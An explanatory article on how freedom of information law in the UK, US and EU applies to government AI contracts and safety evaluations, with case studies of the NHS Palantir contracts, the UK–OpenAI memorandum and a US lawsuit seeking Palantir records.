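# Whether freedom of information law can expose government AI contracts and safety evaluations

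## What freedom of information law covers and how refusals are challenged

Freedom of information (FOI) laws give members of the public a right to records that public bodies hold. A body may withhold all or part of a record on listed grounds, called exemptions. The United States passed its Freedom of Information Act in 1966 and the United Kingdom passed an Act of the same name in 2000, so "FOIA" can mean either. Requesters do not have to say why they want a record. The right covers every kind of recorded information, from signed contracts to emails, but only if the public body holds it or someone else keeps it on the body's behalf. A software company has no duty to answer a request, even if the government is its biggest customer.

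People have used freedom of information laws to seek three kinds of record about government and AI. The first kind covers agreements, either contracts, with their prices and amendments, or memoranda of understanding. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of shared intentions that usually binds nobody and often involves no payment. The second kind covers evaluations of systems that the government uses in its own work, such as an accuracy study of a program that sorts benefit claims. The third covers the government's tests of companies' models. AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. They mainly test frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

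Objections to disclosure vary with the type of record. Releasing a contract could reveal a company's prices and methods. Releasing an evaluation of a government system might show fraudsters how to get round it, or expose candid advice that officials wrote while ministers were still deciding. A test report on a frontier model can contain both the developer's secrets and information that would help people misuse the model, and an intelligence agency may have helped to write it.

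### A UK request, step by step

A requester writes to or emails the public authority and describes the information they want. The authority has 20 working days to say whether it holds the information and either release it or refuse. It can take longer if it needs more time to weigh the public interest, though the regulator's guidance is that this should not normally add more than 20 working days.

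Some requests fail before anyone considers an exemption. A central government department can refuse a request if finding the material would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of staff time at the fixed rate of £25 an hour. In the first quarter of 2026, central government bodies withheld some or all of the information sought in 7,657 requests, and cost was the reason in 2,196 of them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). A request for one named contract will usually stay under the limit, but a request for every email about AI probably won't. Authorities can also refuse vexatious or repeated requests, but they did that only 208 times in the quarter.

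An authority may also neither confirm nor deny that it holds the information when a yes or no would itself reveal something that an exemption protects.

A requester whose request is refused first asks the authority for an internal review, in which a different official should reconsider the decision. The Act does not set a timetable. Under the government's code of practice, requesters have 40 working days to ask for a review, and authorities should answer within 20 working days in most cases.

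The next step is a complaint to the regulator, the Information Commissioner, whose office is known as the ICO. This is free. The Commissioner's staff can demand to see the withheld material, and the case normally ends in a decision notice, a formal ruling that either backs the authority or orders it to release information. The Act sets no deadline for the ruling. On 30 September 2026, a board-led body called the Information Commission took over the Commissioner's functions. The regulator's role and powers stay the same, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), but older rulings carry the Commissioner's name.

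Either side then has 28 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The tribunal can make its own findings of fact and decide the matter afresh, so losing before the Commissioner does not greatly disadvantage a requester. But the tribunal often hears evidence about the disputed document in a closed session, which the authority attends without the requester, so the requester has to argue about a document they have not read.

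The losing party can appeal a First-tier Tribunal decision to the Upper Tribunal only on a point of law and with permission. It has 28 days to ask the First-tier Tribunal for permission and, if that is refused, another month to ask the Upper Tribunal directly. Which tribunal decided a past case matters when using it to predict an outcome, because later First-tier panels must follow Upper Tribunal rulings, but First-tier rulings bind only the parties. Further appeals go to the Court of Appeal and then the Supreme Court.

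In 2022 the Upper Tribunal held that the public interest must be judged as it stood when the authority answered the request, so a tribunal hearing an appeal three years later decides whether the refusal was right when it was made. If the policy has since been announced or the contract has expired, a fresh request may be more likely to succeed than an appeal.

### The UK exemptions

Most UK exemptions carry a public interest test. Section 2(2)(b) of the Act lets an authority withhold information only if the public interest in "maintaining the exemption" outweighs the public interest in disclosure (quoted in full in *Cumulative Public Interest Exemptions in the Supreme Court*, a post on the information law blog Panopticon). If the two are equal, the authority must disclose the information. Absolute exemptions have no such test, so the Act doesn't require disclosure of any information that falls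 within them. Disputes over technology contracts and evaluations mainly involve seven sections of the Act.

| Section | What it protects | What the authority has to show | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about listed security bodies, such as MI5, MI6 and GCHQ | The link to the body; no harm needed | Absolute |
| 24 | National security | That withholding is reasonably necessary to safeguard it | Public interest test |
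| 31 | Law enforcement, including crime prevention, tax collection and immigration control | That disclosure would prejudice it, or would be likely to | Public interest test |
| 35 | The making of government policy, and communications between ministers | That the information relates to it; no harm needed | Public interest test |
| 36 | Candid advice and discussion, and the conduct of public affairs | A designated person's reasonable opinion that disclosure would do harm, or would be likely to | Public interest test |
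| 41 | Confidences received from someone else | That the person who confided the information could sue over its release and win | Absolute |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | That it is a trade secret, or that disclosure would prejudice someone's commercial interests, or would be likely to | Public interest test |

Section 23 is the hardest exemption to overcome. It covers information that a listed body supplied "directly or indirectly", and also any information that relates to one, however harmless. Section 24 covers national security material that falls outside section 23. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that either exemption applies, and the certificate can be challenged through a separate appeal to the tribunal. Under section 24, however, the certificate establishes only that national security requires the exemption. The public interest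 test still applies, and a requester can in principle win on it.

Sections 35 and 36 both protect ongoing deliberation, but an authority cannot apply both to the same information. Only government departments can use Section 35, which covers any information that relates to the formulation or development of policy. The case for using it weakens once ministers have announced their decision. Other public bodies can also use Section 36, which depends on the opinion of a "qualified person". In a government department, that person is a minister. The tribunal asks whether a reasonable person could hold that opinion. That standard is easy to meet, so most of the argument is about the public interest test.

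Section 41 is an absolute exemption, so it is not subject to the usual public interest test, but its protection for suppliers is limited. It covers only information that the authority obtained from someone else, so terms that the two sides negotiated are not normally covered. The tribunal must also consider whether a claim for breach of confidence would succeed, including whether it would fail on a public interest defence. The public interest is therefore still weighed, but the burden is reversed, and the case for disclosure must be strong enough to override the duty of confidence.

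That leaves section 43 as the usual ground for holding back prices and technical detail, and section 31 as the usual ground for holding back anything that might help people evade a system. Both turn on prejudice. The test comes from *Hogan v Information Commissioner*, a 2006 decision of the Information Tribunal, which heard these appeals before the First-tier Tribunal existed. Hogan had asked Oxford City Council for the identification numbers of its vehicles, and the council feared that criminals would use them to clone cars. The tribunal set out three steps:

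1. The authority names the interest at stake, and it has to be one that the exemption protects.
2. It shows that disclosure would cause the harm, and that the harm is "real, actual or of substance".
3. It shows how likely the harm is. "Would prejudice" means more probable than not. "Would be likely to prejudice" means a real and significant risk, which can be less than even odds but has to be more than a hypothetical or remote possibility.

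An authority that claims only the lower level of likelihood can meet the exemption's threshold more easily, but its argument then carries less weight in the public interest test. A department that refuses to release the day rates in an AI contract, for example, has to explain who would use the rates, in which negotiation, and what the supplier would lose. A general claim that suppliers dislike publicity is not enough. Tribunals have also wanted evidence of the supplier's own concerns, because an official's guess about them proves little.

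### Adding exemptions together

Authorities usually claim several exemptions when they can. Until recently this had limited benefit, because the Commissioner weighed each exemption separately against the case for disclosure. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Department for Business and Trade v The Information Commissioner* (2025) allowed exemptions to be weighed together.

The case began in November 2017, when a journalist named Montague asked for information about the working groups preparing trade deals for after Brexit. The department withheld part of it under section 27, which protects international relations, and section 35. The Commissioner agreed with the department. The First-tier Tribunal asked on its own initiative whether it could add together the public interests behind the two exemptions, decided that it could, and dismissed the relevant part of Montague's appeal. The Commissioner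 thought this was wrong in law and joined Montague in appealing. The Upper Tribunal ruled for them, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the department. On 23 July 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed the Commissioner's appeal by three to two.

Lord Sales and Lord Burrows, with whom Lord Lloyd-Jones agreed, reasoned that because the purpose of the test is to decide where the public interest lies, leaving out considerations that Parliament listed as reasons for secrecy gives an incomplete answer. They read "any provision" in section 2(2) as meaning one or more provisions, and took "in all the circumstances" to include the fact that several exemptions apply. They also thought that weighing the exemptions separately was more artificial than weighing them together. Lord Richards and Sir Declan Morgan dissented. They pointed out that the Act has a series of distinct exemptions and no single test for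 secrecy, and that nobody had relied on adding the exemptions together between the Act's passage and this case. They saw a real risk that decision makers would take a broad view of the public interest and skip the careful weighing of each exemption.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect, though tribunals don't use numbers. Suppose a department holds an evaluation of a fraud-detection model, and the public interest in releasing it scores 6. The risk of helping fraudsters (section 31) and the harm to the supplier (section 43) each score 4. If the exemptions are weighed separately, neither outweighs the public interest in release, so the department has to release the evaluation. Added together they score 8, which is enough for the department to withhold it.

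Two limits follow from the logic of the sum. First, if both exemptions partly describe the same harm, such as the supplier's losses after fraudsters beat its product, counting that harm twice inflates the total. If 2 points overlap, the corrected score is 6 to 6, and the information must be released. Second, the sum applies only to information that falls within both exemptions. If a requester shows that section 31 does not cover the chapter on staff training, for instance, the case for withholding that chapter under section 43 must outweigh the public interest in disclosure by itself. Requesters therefore now have more to gain from contesting, passage by passage, whether each exemption applies at all before any weighing begins.

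*Supreme Court Narrows the Route To FOI Disclosure* (39 Essex Chambers, 2025) argues that the ruling makes it harder for citizens to get information. This is true only where no single exemption would outweigh the case for disclosure but several combined would. AI evaluations seem likely to meet that condition often, because the same pages can touch on security, law enforcement, policy and commerce. The majority applied the same approach to the duty to say whether information is held, so an authority can also combine its reasons for refusing to confirm or deny that it holds the information.

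### The United States and the European Union

The US Act has nine exemptions, and five of them matter most here. Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or permits the agency to keep secret. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person, where "confidential" has depended since 2019 mainly on whether the company keeps the information private. Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including drafts and advice that came before a decision. Exemption 7 covers law enforcement records whose release would cause one of six listed harms, such as revealing investigative techniques. The Act has no general public interest test like the British one, but since 2016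 agencies have had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from disclosure, unless another law forbids disclosure. They must also release any segregable information, meaning whatever is left once they remove the exempt parts. An agency has 20 working days to respond, and a requester who is refused appeals first to the head of the agency. After that, or at once if the agency has missed its deadline, the requester can sue in a federal district court. The judge considers the case afresh, and the burden of proof is on the agency. The agency usually tries to meet that burden with sworn declarations and a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision. It gives American requesters an itemised account of what exists, which British requesters often lack and which can be informative even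 if the records are never released.

In the EU, Regulation 1049/2001 gives citizens and residents a right to documents held by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and other legislation extends it to most EU agencies. The institution has 15 working days to answer, which it can extend by another 15 in exceptional cases. After a refusal, the applicant has 15 working days to send a "confirmatory application", the equivalent of an internal review, and the same time limits apply to the reply. After a second refusal, the applicant can complain to the European Ombudsman, whose findings do not bind the institution, or bring a case in the EU's General Court within two months. The exceptions in Article 4(1), including public security, defence and personal privacy, have no public interest test. Article 4(2) protects commercial interests, legal advice and the purpose of inspections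 and audits, and Article 4(3) protects internal decision-making from serious harm, but documents covered by either must be released if there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". When one of these exceptions applies, the default is therefore secrecy, unlike under the UK test, where the public interest in secrecy has to outweigh the public interest in disclosure. As in the US, the institution has to release the parts of a document that no exception covers.

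### The odds and the wait

UK central government bodies received 20,592 requests from January to March 2026. Of these, 14,639 were resolvable, meaning the body held the information and could decide whether to release it. The Cabinet Office reports that the bodies granted 37% of resolvable requests in full and withheld all the information in 32%. Most of the rest were partial refusals, and some were still pending. Leaving out refusals for cost, vexatiousness or repetition raises the share granted in full to 44%. The body did not hold the information in another 3,932 cases, nearly a fifth of all requests.

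The share of requests that government bodies granted in full fell from 57% in 2010 to 34% in 2023 and 29% in 2024, according to Democracy for Sale's *Government transparency hits new record low* (2025). It had risen to 37% by the spring of 2025, according to an earlier edition of the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics*. These figures are of little use for predicting the outcome of a request for an AI contract, because many of the requests they count are of a very different kind. The National Archives alone received more than a quarter of the requests in early 2026, after the Ministry of Defence began sending it millions of old service records, and the exemption that authorities cite most is the one for personal information.

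Authorities answered 89% of requests on time in that quarter, up from 76% a year earlier, though "on time" includes permitted extensions. The rate for the main departments fell from 91% to 88%.

Challenging a refusal is often worthwhile. Rosenbaum (2026) notes in *Asking for more* that internal reviews partly or fully overturned the original refusal in 28% of cases in 2025. Rosenbaum, who trains people in using FOI, attributes this to incentives, because officials fear trouble for releasing something they shouldn't have but face little blame for a refusal that a colleague later reverses. People who ask for a review presumably have better cases than those who give up, so the figure does not mean that 28% of all refusals are wrong, but it does suggest that a first refusal is a weak guide to what the law allows.

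The next stage is a complaint to the ICO, which received more than 10,000 FOI complaints in 2025/26, a rise of over 40%, according to the trade publication Local Government Lawyer. Requests to government departments rose by 21% in 2025, to 46,545, and Rosenbaum thinks that chatbots, which suggest FOI requests and offer to draft them, are probably one cause. Ministers were reportedly considering a lower cost limit in 2026, which would let departments reject more requests as too expensive. Montague's dispute went to the Supreme Court, which ruled nearly eight years after the request.

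American volumes are far larger. Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). They closed about half of the requests they processed for procedural reasons, most often because they found no records. When they did decide what to release, they released everything in 18.9% of cases, part in 74.8% and nothing in 6.3%. The figure for partial releases is hard to interpret, because a partial release can be a report with one name blacked out or a report with only its title left. The exemptions that matter for AI deals are rarely cited. Exemption 4, which covers commercial information, makes up 0.68% of the exemptions cited, and Exemption 1, which covers classified information, makes up 0.21%, while two privacy exemptions make up 61%.

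The delays are probably a better guide. At the end of the year 339,671 requests were past their legal deadline, 27% more than a year before. Over the same period full-time FOIA staff fell by 16% at 25 of the largest departments and agencies, according to the federal FOIA ombudsman's office (OGIS) in *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Requests that agencies class as simple took 49 days on average. A request for a contract file and its correspondence would usually be classed as complex, and a quarter of complex requests took more than 100 days. Administrative appeals took 94 days on average across the government and 195 at the Department of War (formerly Defense), and the backlog of appeals more than doubled to 11,652. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has spent more than a decade litigating requests for journalists, writes in the Knight First Amendment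 Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that even a simple request took an average of 171 days at the Department of Education. He says many reporters have stopped using the law for anything with a deadline shorter than a book's.

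## NHS contracts with Palantir

Campaigners and journalists have been trying since 2020 to find out the terms on which Palantir works for the National Health Service (NHS). Palantir is an American company whose software joins up an organisation's separate databases so that staff can search and analyse them together. Its NHS deals are probably the best British guide to how much the public can learn about a large government data or AI contract, because people have sought details of them through freedom of information (FOI) requests, complaints to the regulator and threats of legal action.

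### The Covid-19 data store

The government set up the NHS Covid-19 Data Store in March 2020 to bring together information about the pandemic. Palantir supplied its Foundry software under an emergency contract for a nominal £1, as Computer Weekly reports in *Privacy campaigners hail legal victory over Hancock and Palantir*. Google, Microsoft and the British AI company Faculty also had contracts.

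Foxglove, a legal campaign group, asked for details on 3 April. According to Foxglove's *BREAKTHROUGH*, officials at first argued that the companies' commercial interests might outweigh the public interest in transparency. Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy then launched a legal challenge, which they announced in May in *Why is the UK government hiding its NHS data deals* (2020). Computer Weekly reported that the government handed over the contracts in June, before the two organisations could go to court.

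A £1 contract has hardly any pricing to keep confidential, and the controversial terms were about intellectual property. openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals* reports that the contracts originally gave the companies rights over what they made, and let them train their models on NHS data and profit from the access. Government lawyers replied that an amendment to Faculty's contract had fixed this, but they did not release the amendment. openDemocracy also found that terms had changed after the first FOI requests arrived. Anyone who asks only for "the contract" may therefore receive terms that no longer apply, so asking for every amendment as well is safer.

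Palantir's next contract was worth £23 million over two years and started on 12 December 2020. NHS England awarded it through G-Cloud 11, a government purchasing framework that doesn't require a published tender, and the public learned of it nine days later from openDemocracy and Foxglove (Digital Health, *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data*, 2020). The ICO (2021) found in January that NHS England had not answered an FOI request for its Foundry agreements within 20 working days. In April the ICO (2021) found that the health department had also missed this deadline for a request about a two-year Palantir contract. The ICO gave each body another 35 days to reply, but neither notice addressed whether the information was exempt, so a requester who had already waited months could still have received a refusal.

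### The Federated Data Platform contract

In November 2023 NHS England awarded a much larger contract to a Palantir-led consortium that included Accenture and PwC. The contract was for the Federated Data Platform, software that hospitals and other NHS bodies use to share and analyse their data. NHS England's *Procurement* page values the deal at £330 million over seven years, for up to 240 organisations. The award notice, NHS England's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023), describes that figure as a forecast, not a commitment. The published contract appeared to cover only about the first three years, to 15 February 2027, at a value of £182 million.

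NHS England published the 586-page contract on 22 December 2023, the last working day before Christmas, with 417 pages (71%) completely blanked out. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024) counted redactions on 259 of the 272 pages in the second part and 164 of the 242 in the third. (These add up to 423 rather than 417, perhaps because a few pages were only partly redacted.) The redactions hid most of the section on protecting personal data, the references to financial reports on the platform and when they were due, and details of key staff and their responsibilities. A spokesman blamed the contract's size and complexity, commercial sensitivities and data security, and said work on the final redactions was continuing.

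NHS England had also redacted three-quarters of a related contract with IQVIA, a company supplying privacy technology for the platform. Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings public-interest cases, sent a legal letter challenging both sets of redactions. NHS England replied on 26 February 2024 and promised a revised version within two weeks, according to UKAuthority's *NHS England to republish Palantir patient data contract with fewer redactions*. It missed that deadline, but by 28 March it had published fuller versions of both contracts, including the sections on personal data.

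The correspondence also produced an admission that the parties were still negotiating parts of the Palantir contract, including a section on personal data, after signing it. Good Law Project's *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir’s NHS data contract* (2024) treats this as a question of whether the procurement was fair. It also matters for FOI, because the Act gives access to information an authority holds when it receives a request, so a requester can't obtain a clause that hasn't been written yet.

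Both releases, in 2020 and 2024, followed threats of legal action, and no decision notice had ordered either. The threats worked within months, which is fast compared with FOI appeals, but they required lawyers and a public campaign. Later requesters also benefited from the releases. When someone asked a Nottinghamshire health board for documents about the platform in late 2025, the board referred them to the published contract, with its memorandum of understanding and data processing agreement (NN ICB, 2025).

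Published documents can still be misleading. In July 2026 NHS England apologised because its data protection impact assessment, which should explain who can see patient data, had misdescribed suppliers' staff access. The Next Web's *NHS England admits its paperwork hid that Palantir staff can see identifiable data* explains that some of these staff can see identifiable patient information for specific technical purposes.

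### The rulings of 2026

In response to a request about payments to Palantir, NHS England withheld copies of the invoices under section 43 (commercial interests), section 41 (confidences) and section 31 (law enforcement). On 30 April 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office ordered it to disclose the pricing because neither section 41 nor section 43 applied (ICO, 2026). NHS England could withhold the layout under section 31, but only where it revealed the format or template, presumably because a fraudster could copy it. The decision is useful evidence about AI contracts in general because the contract was live and the figures were a named supplier's prices.

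The ICO has also ordered partial disclosure of a Palantir contract outside the NHS. Leicestershire Police claimed that national security, law enforcement and commercial interests justified withholding information about its dealings with the company. In January the ICO (2026) let the force withhold most of the information but ordered it to disclose most of a contract document, finding that no exemption covered those parts. The force also refused a request for a redacted copy of its contract, calling the request vexatious. The ICO (2026) rejected that argument in April and again ordered disclosure, except for the passages it had already found exempt.

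Advice to ministers has been harder to get. On 17 March the ICO (2026) held that the health department could withhold information about the platform contract under the section 35 exemption for policy-making. This appears to be the ruling that the news outlet Democracy for Sale is challenging with Good Law Project's support. Good Law Project's *Streeting refuses to publish secret Palantir NHS briefings* (2026) describes the disputed papers as briefings for Wes Streeting, then health secretary, and the minister Karin Smyth. According to its *Make the government come clean about Palantir*, the Commissioner accepted that they "contain significant material" about the software and "its potential use in future".

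Good Law Project argues that a system already running in hospitals is no longer a policy under development. This argument is reasonable for advice on how the existing platform works and what risks it carries, but weaker for advice on whether to extend the contract, which ministers had not decided when the department refused the request. A tribunal could separate the two kinds of advice passage by passage. The challenge was still pending on 2 November, when Good Law Project's *We’re in court to make ministers come clean on Palantir* (2026) reported that it was in the High Court, although appeals against decision notices normally go to the First-tier Tribunal.

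Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) reports that two weeks later, on 16 November, the government announced that Palantir's contract would end in March 2029 and that a transition to other suppliers would begin in January. The contract will therefore run about two years past its original end date. The announcement may not help the existing challenge much, because tribunals judge the public interest as it stood at the time of the refusal, but it should strengthen a new request for the advice on extending the contract.

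The published contract allowed outsiders to challenge a government review's reported conclusion. The Financial Times had reported that the review considered it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026) responded in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* that the contract already obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support if the NHS ends it. Hegarty works for Foxglove, which wants Palantir out of the NHS, but anyone can check the clause. By contrast, Foxglove's *Email your MP* campaign was asking supporters on 23 November to press for publication of the extension's terms.

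### Why agreed terms are rarely confidential

The leading freedom of information case on contracts is *Derry City Council v The Information Commissioner* (2006). In January 2005 Brian Hutton, a journalist at the Belfast Telegraph, asked the council how much Ryanair paid to use the council-owned airport. The deal was in a fax that Ryanair had sent in 1999, marked "private and confidential". The council eventually released the fax but withheld the details of airport charges, ground handling charges and marketing support. The Commissioner ordered it to release those as well, and the council lost its appeal to the Information Tribunal.

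The claim under section 41 depended on whether the council had "obtained" the terms from Ryanair. The airline had written the fax, but the tribunal held that once the council accepted the terms, they became part of an agreement made by both sides and so fell outside the section. The same reasoning covers most of a signed technology contract, even if the supplier's lawyers drafted all of it, and is the main reason section 41 usually fails for contracts.

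The tribunal also rejected the commercial arguments. It heard from the council's chief executive and the airport manager. Ryanair took no part and gave no evidence of harm, so the tribunal declined to speculate about it. The airport had never made a profit and relied on council money, so local people had a strong interest in the terms. Those terms guaranteed Ryanair £250,000 a year for five years for promotion, according to the news report *Ryanair 'assured £1m to fly in'*, preserved by News Sniffer. Hutton had asked what Ryanair paid the council, but one of the hidden headings concerned payments from the council to Ryanair.

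Two years later the tribunal applied the law to a technology contract. The Department of Health had hired Methods Consulting in 2003 to build and support a recruitment website for the NHS. The department claimed exemptions under section 41, section 43 and section 44, which covers information that another law forbids an authority to release. The ICO (2008) rejected all three and ordered the department to disclose the whole contract. In *Dept of Health v IC* (2008), the Information Tribunal agreed about sections 41 and 44 but found that section 43 protected part of the contract. It went through the clauses and schedules and listed in a table what the department had to release, so the department could withhold some commercial details but not the whole contract.

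Later rulings on government technology have been similar. The ICO's *Department of Health (Decision Notice)* (2009) rejected the use of the section 41 and 43 exemptions to withhold a contract to build the NHS's national broadband network. A year later, the First-tier Tribunal ordered the Department for Work and Pensions to release most of the contract, risk assessment and costs for the Government Gateway, a system for using public services online that Atos designed and ran, according to SCL's *Gateway to Information* (2010). The risk assessment is closer to an AI safety evaluation than anything else in these early cases.

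Two parties cannot contract out of the Freedom of Information Act, so a clause promising to keep the whole agreement secret does not bind the Commissioner or a tribunal. A clause can show that the supplier expected secrecy for particular material it actually handed over, such as a technical design in a schedule. That supports a claim under section 41 but does not settle it. The clause's wording also matters. Ryanair's clause required secrecy only "until announced publicly by Ryanair", and flights had started in July 1999.

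### What suppliers can still keep secret

One of suppliers' three main arguments for secrecy is that a contract can reveal how a company builds up its prices, including its costs and margins. The Commissioner accepted this in the ICO's *Plymouth Primary Care Trust (Decision Notice)* (2008), which concerned a contract for an independent treatment centre. Section 41 protected the passages showing how the provider had calculated its prices, but the trust had to disclose nearly everything else. The distinction fits the Palantir invoices well, because an invoice shows a price but not how the company calculated it.

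Security is the argument most likely to succeed for withholding information about an AI system, since a description of how the system controls access or detects intruders could help someone attack it. But the argument covers only the passages that would help an attacker. NHS England cited data security as a reason for its redactions in 2023, then released the section on protecting personal data three months later, which suggests it had redacted far more than security required.

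Rivals could use a supplier's disclosed rates to undercut it in later bids, and its other customers could demand the same discount. The authority may also have its own commercial interest, since it will want to negotiate again. A tribunal will apply the prejudice test to any such argument.

The argument for withholding prices usually weakens as a contract ages. When the Commissioner ordered disclosure of the Ryanair terms, a main reason was that the agreement was six years old, according to Out-Law News' *Disclose Ryanair agreement, watchdog orders Council*. Annual passenger numbers at the airport had risen from about 54,000 before the deal to about 239,000, so an airline negotiating in 2005 would have learned little from a price set in 1999, when the airport was nearly empty. Software prices probably become outdated faster, because products and volumes change within a year or two. But prices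 can become more sensitive again for a while. If the NHS invites bids to replace Palantir, the company's current rates will be more useful to its competitors than they were in April 2026, when the ICO ordered their release. Someone who wants those figures would do better to ask before a competition opens.

Defeating a section 41 claim doesn't guarantee disclosure. The drug company Gilead asked NHS England for the costs behind the standard payment that hospitals receive for CAR-T, a cancer treatment that uses a patient's own immune cells. NHS England relied only on section 41, and the Commissioner agreed. After Gilead appealed, NHS England added sections 36 and 43, arguing among other things that detailed costs would help companies set their prices. It had collected figures from seven hospital trusts but had asked only two of them for their views on disclosure. In *Gilead Sciences Limited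 v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal decided that section 41 did not apply, but that NHS England could withhold the figures under section 36, which protects candid discussion and the conduct of public affairs, so Gilead received no further information.

Requesters will find it harder to get information that a supplier did provide in confidence. In *United Kingdom Research & Innovation v The Information Commissioner* (2026), the Upper Tribunal overturned part of a First-tier Tribunal decision that had treated section 41 like an ordinary exemption with a public interest test. The public interest must be "exceptional" to defeat a claim for breach of confidence, so it now matters more whether an authority "obtained" the information or agreed it with the supplier.

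### Records that stay with the contractor

Many of the records that would show how an AI system performs never reach the government. The Act covers information that a company holds on an authority's behalf, but not what it holds for its own purposes. NHS England's *Contract explainer* describes Palantir as a "processor", which handles NHS data only as an NHS user directs. By that description, the Act still covers NHS data on the platform when it is stored on a contractor's machines, although exemptions protect patients' records. The Act would not normally cover Palantir's own engineering notes, internal tests and profit calculations.

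Some records, perhaps including logs of what supplier staff have looked at, fall between these. The contract often decides the matter, because it determines who owns such records and whether the authority can call for them. Reporting clauses are therefore more useful than they look, since a requester who knows that a supplier must deliver a financial or performance report on a certain date can ask for that report by name once the authority has received it. NHS England's first redactions hid this kind of information about the financial reports. In the dispute over the invoices, NHS England told the ICO that it held no other information that answered the remaining questions, and the ICO accepted this on the balance of probabilities.

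### The duty to publish contracts

Since February 2025 the Procurement Act 2023 has required authorities to publish many contracts without waiting for a request. An authority must announce a new public contract within 30 days. If the contract's estimated value is above £5 million, the authority must also publish a copy within 90 days and, in most cases, the three performance measures it thinks matter most. The limits are 120 and 180 days for "light touch" contracts, which cover certain services such as social care.

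Section 94 allows redactions for national security, and for sensitive commercial information if there is an overriding public interest in withholding it. The government's *Guidance* on contract details notices lists other exceptions. Private utilities don't have to publish, and neither do devolved Welsh authorities and Northern Irish authorities in most cases. Contracts below £5 million require only a notice. Palantir's first NHS contract, priced at £1, would have fallen below that threshold despite the importance of its terms, and so would a free trial of a chatbot.

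Contract extensions can also go unpublished. An authority must normally publish the changed text when it modifies a contract worth more than £5 million, and Trowers & Hamlins' *The Procurement Act 2023* puts the deadline at 90 days. But this duty applies only when the authority must issue a change notice, and the official guidance exempts extensions that use an option included in the original notice. The Palantir health contract also predates the Act, and older procurements generally stay under the older rules. Seeing the terms of the extension to 2029 will therefore probably require an FOI request or a voluntary release.

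Authorities don't always comply even when the duty is clear. In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced that it would award Palantir a three-year contract worth £240.6 million without competition (MOD, 2025). It published neither the contract nor a reason for withholding it, and said that a redacted copy was available on request. Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, points out that the Act has no such provision. An official blamed an "admin error" and the ministry promised to publish the contract "imminently", but it had not appeared by 12 November 2026, more than six months after the deadline. Amin also cites research by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, which found that three in ten contracts signed under the Act remained unpublished.

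Missing contracts are a particular problem when a deal was awarded without competition, because there are no rival bids or scoring papers to show why the supplier won. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reports procurement data showing that public bodies had signed more than 280 such AI deals since Labour took office in 2024. A requester can at least use the Act's publication deadline as leverage, because an authority that should already have published a contract will struggle to explain why releasing it under FOI would be harmful.

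### The OpenAI memorandum

Some of the government's most prominent AI deals are not contracts, so the publication duty doesn't cover them. In July 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and published the full text, so no freedom of information request is needed to read it. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is "voluntary, not legally binding", and it presents most of its specific plans as things the parties "may" do. These include using AI in areas such as justice, defence and education, exploring whether OpenAI could take part in AI Growth Zones (a government scheme for building AI infrastructure), and expanding OpenAI's work with the AI Security Institute through a "technical information sharing programme".

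The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the memorandum gives OpenAI no access to public data and commits the government to no spending (Narayan, 2025, *OpenAI*). That answer covers only the memorandum, which expressly leaves room for binding agreements and future procurement, any of which could include data access or payment.

Requesters therefore have to ask about the work done under the memorandum. A request for everything connected with it would probably exceed the cost limit. Requesters would do better to ask for a list of the projects begun, the minutes of a named meeting, or any later agreement with OpenAI on data or testing. The department may truthfully answer that it holds nothing, which would suggest that no work has started.

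The exemptions also apply differently than they do to a contract. Section 41 would give little protection to terms that DSIT and OpenAI had negotiated. It fits technical information that OpenAI sends to the government about its models much better, because the department would have obtained that information from the company, probably on a promise of confidence. The sharing programme could produce the records of most interest to anyone worried about AI safety, and the case for withholding them under section 41 would be at its strongest.

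## US government contracts with Palantir, OpenAI and other AI suppliers

On 21 April 2026 the nonprofit watchdog American Oversight sued five US federal agencies for records of their dealings with Palantir, the company that runs the NHS platform. The agencies were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration. According to American Oversight's *Complaint* (2026), the group had requested the records from all five ten months earlier, on 18 June 2025.

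The request covered every contract, subcontract and memorandum of understanding with Palantir, the rules on the company's access to personal data, and any analysis Palantir had given the agencies based on their records. It also covered emails between named senior officials and Palantir, and any email those officials had sent containing one of six words, including "Foundry" and "Thiel" (Peter Thiel co-founded the company). On the day it sued, American Oversight (2026) said it wanted to know how the government was using personal data and what safeguards existed.

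Only the IRS had released anything by then. In February 2026 it sent 619 redacted pages in response to the part of the request about contracts, and in April it sent duplicates. The CDC extended its deadline and then stopped responding. Homeland Security and ICE only acknowledged the request, and the Social Security Administration wrote only about fees and deadlines. The contracts probably came first because an official can find a contract file by its number, whereas someone has to search for and read years of email.

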